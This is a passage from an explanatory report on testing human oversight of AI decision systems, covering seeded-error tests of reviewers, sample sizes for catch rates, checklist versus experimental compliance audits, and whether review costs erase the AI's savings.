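2. Change some of the AI's outputs in ways the system really fails, such as leaving out a payslip or citing the wrong rule.
3. Put these cases in the ordinary queue, along with some whose outputs are correct, and make sure the result can't reach a claimant.
4. Count how many errors the reviewer rejects, and how many correct outputs.
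5. Tell the reviewer the result soon afterwards.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports such a test. Researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each assessment. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, compared with 1.7 for the reviewers in the earlier example. The experts caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, a difference that a single catch rate would hide.

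The experts could also revise their own ratings of the videos, and did so for 21% of ratings when the AI's assessment contained a planted error and 17% when it was correct. The revisions alone would barely show that the experts could tell good assessments from bad ones. A review test should therefore record both whether the person doubted the output and what happened to the case. If reviewers often have doubts but accept the output anyway, more training in spotting errors won't help much.

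#### How many errors are enough

A few seeded errors say little about a reviewer. For a 95% margin of error m and an expected catch rate H, the number needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × H × (1 − H) / m²

An employer that wants to measure a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points needs about 96 seeded errors. At two a day, that takes 48 working days, or nearly ten weeks. Halving the margin to five points would take about 384 errors, or 192 working days.

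An employer comparing an old quota with a new one would need nearly 400 seeded errors under each to have a good chance of detecting that the new quota had raised the catch rate from 50% to 60%. At two seeded errors a day, one reviewer would take most of a year to see each set, while five reviewers would take about eight weeks. An employer that wants to test working conditions should therefore combine its reviewers' results, although it will learn less about each person that way.

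Seeding errors more often produces results sooner but also changes the performance being measured, because people look harder when they find errors often. In the example, a reviewer's 60 daily files contain about three natural errors. Adding two files with seeded errors raises the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 8%. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, the same two files would roughly quadruple the share, and the reviewer would probably perform better than in a week without seeded errors.

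The false alarm rate is quicker to measure, because most outputs are correct. Estimating a rate of 5% to within two points takes about 460 correct outputs. An auditor who rechecks 30 decisions a day would cover that many in just over three weeks, but the estimate would include the auditor's own mistakes.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, or warn each other about them. If managers use the results to punish reviewers, they may reject too many outputs to protect themselves. The AP warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, depending partly on how the employer carries it out and explains it. Giving individuals their results privately and reporting only the team's figures to management would reduce the risk.

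### Checklists and experiments

Regulators will have to choose between checking that the conditions for good review exist and testing whether review works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses the drawbacks of each. An auditor with a checklist might confirm that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. This is quick and resembles how auditors already check other products. But an organisation could meet every item on the checklist and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The checklist also has no obvious end, since auditors could always add another detail about the reviewers' skills or working hours.

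An experiment would have reviewers oversee the system for a set period and measure whether they detected errors and intervened correctly. This gives much better evidence, but it needs people who can design and interpret such studies. The results may not apply to another workplace, and the employer might have to repeat the test whenever the AI or the staff changed. Langer and colleagues worry that small businesses in particular lack the resources for compliance work.

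They suggest combining the two, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong. It would be better to use the checklist first to find obvious failures, such as 72 seconds for a six-minute file, and then test every post that passes.

A version of that test using seeded errors would take less work. Reviewing the 96 errors needed for a rough estimate of the catch rate would take 9.6 hours, spread over 48 days. If an expert needed an hour to prepare and check each error, that would add 96 hours. Several small employers using the same product could share the preparation, or the provider could supply a bank of test cases, though it would have an interest in making them easy.

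Employers would still need to know what catch rate is good enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", especially if the organisation justifies its arrangements afterwards. One safeguard is to set the target catch rate and an acceptable false alarm rate before the test. Green's proposal to require proof before adoption would go further.

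### Whether support removes the savings

Whether the AI is still worth buying with this much review depends mainly on how long the work took before. In the staffing example, full review, second checks, audits and seeded errors take about 7¼ minutes per output. If a person needs 20 minutes to decide a case unaided, 300 cases take 100 hours, and the AI with a well-supported review team saves nearly 64 of them. If a person needs only seven minutes, the AI saves no staff time.

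Nevada's appeals show the same range within a single job. A review of 10 to 30 minutes saves a lot of time on rulings that used to take several hours, but none on those that took ten minutes, which the referee might as well write. The agency could limit the tool to long rulings if it can tell in advance which those are.

The choice of AI also affects the cost of review. In the comparison of GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, which Wang and colleagues also cite, the two were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed more human review. At 300 outputs a day and six minutes per check, the difference is nearly three hours of review a day, or about half a post. A buyer who compared only accuracy and price would miss this difference. DLA Piper recommends that buyers ask, before signing a contract, whether they can build a workable oversight process around the product.

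In other cases, the full cost of review will exceed the savings from using the AI. The employer then has to choose between reviewing fewer files, automating openly where the law allows it, and doing without the AI. Cutting the time per file saves money only by giving up the check that was supposed to make the AI safe to use.

The harder problem is that the employer pays for the reviewers while other people bear the cost of errors. In the selective review example, the four extra reviewers, paid £15 an hour, would catch 4.8 more errors a day for £360, or £75 per error. If each of those errors would have cost a claimant £500, the checks are well worth the money, provided that false alarms do little harm. But the agency's budget includes the reviewers' pay and leaves out what claimants save.

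Good support can't make up for a bad system either. The EDPS warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. It doesn't define "frequent", but twelve corrections a day among 300 benefits decisions might be enough, given the harm a wrong refusal can do. The warning also gives managers a reason to keep overrides low to make a poor system look fit for use, so someone other than the system's owner should measure the errors that reviewers miss.
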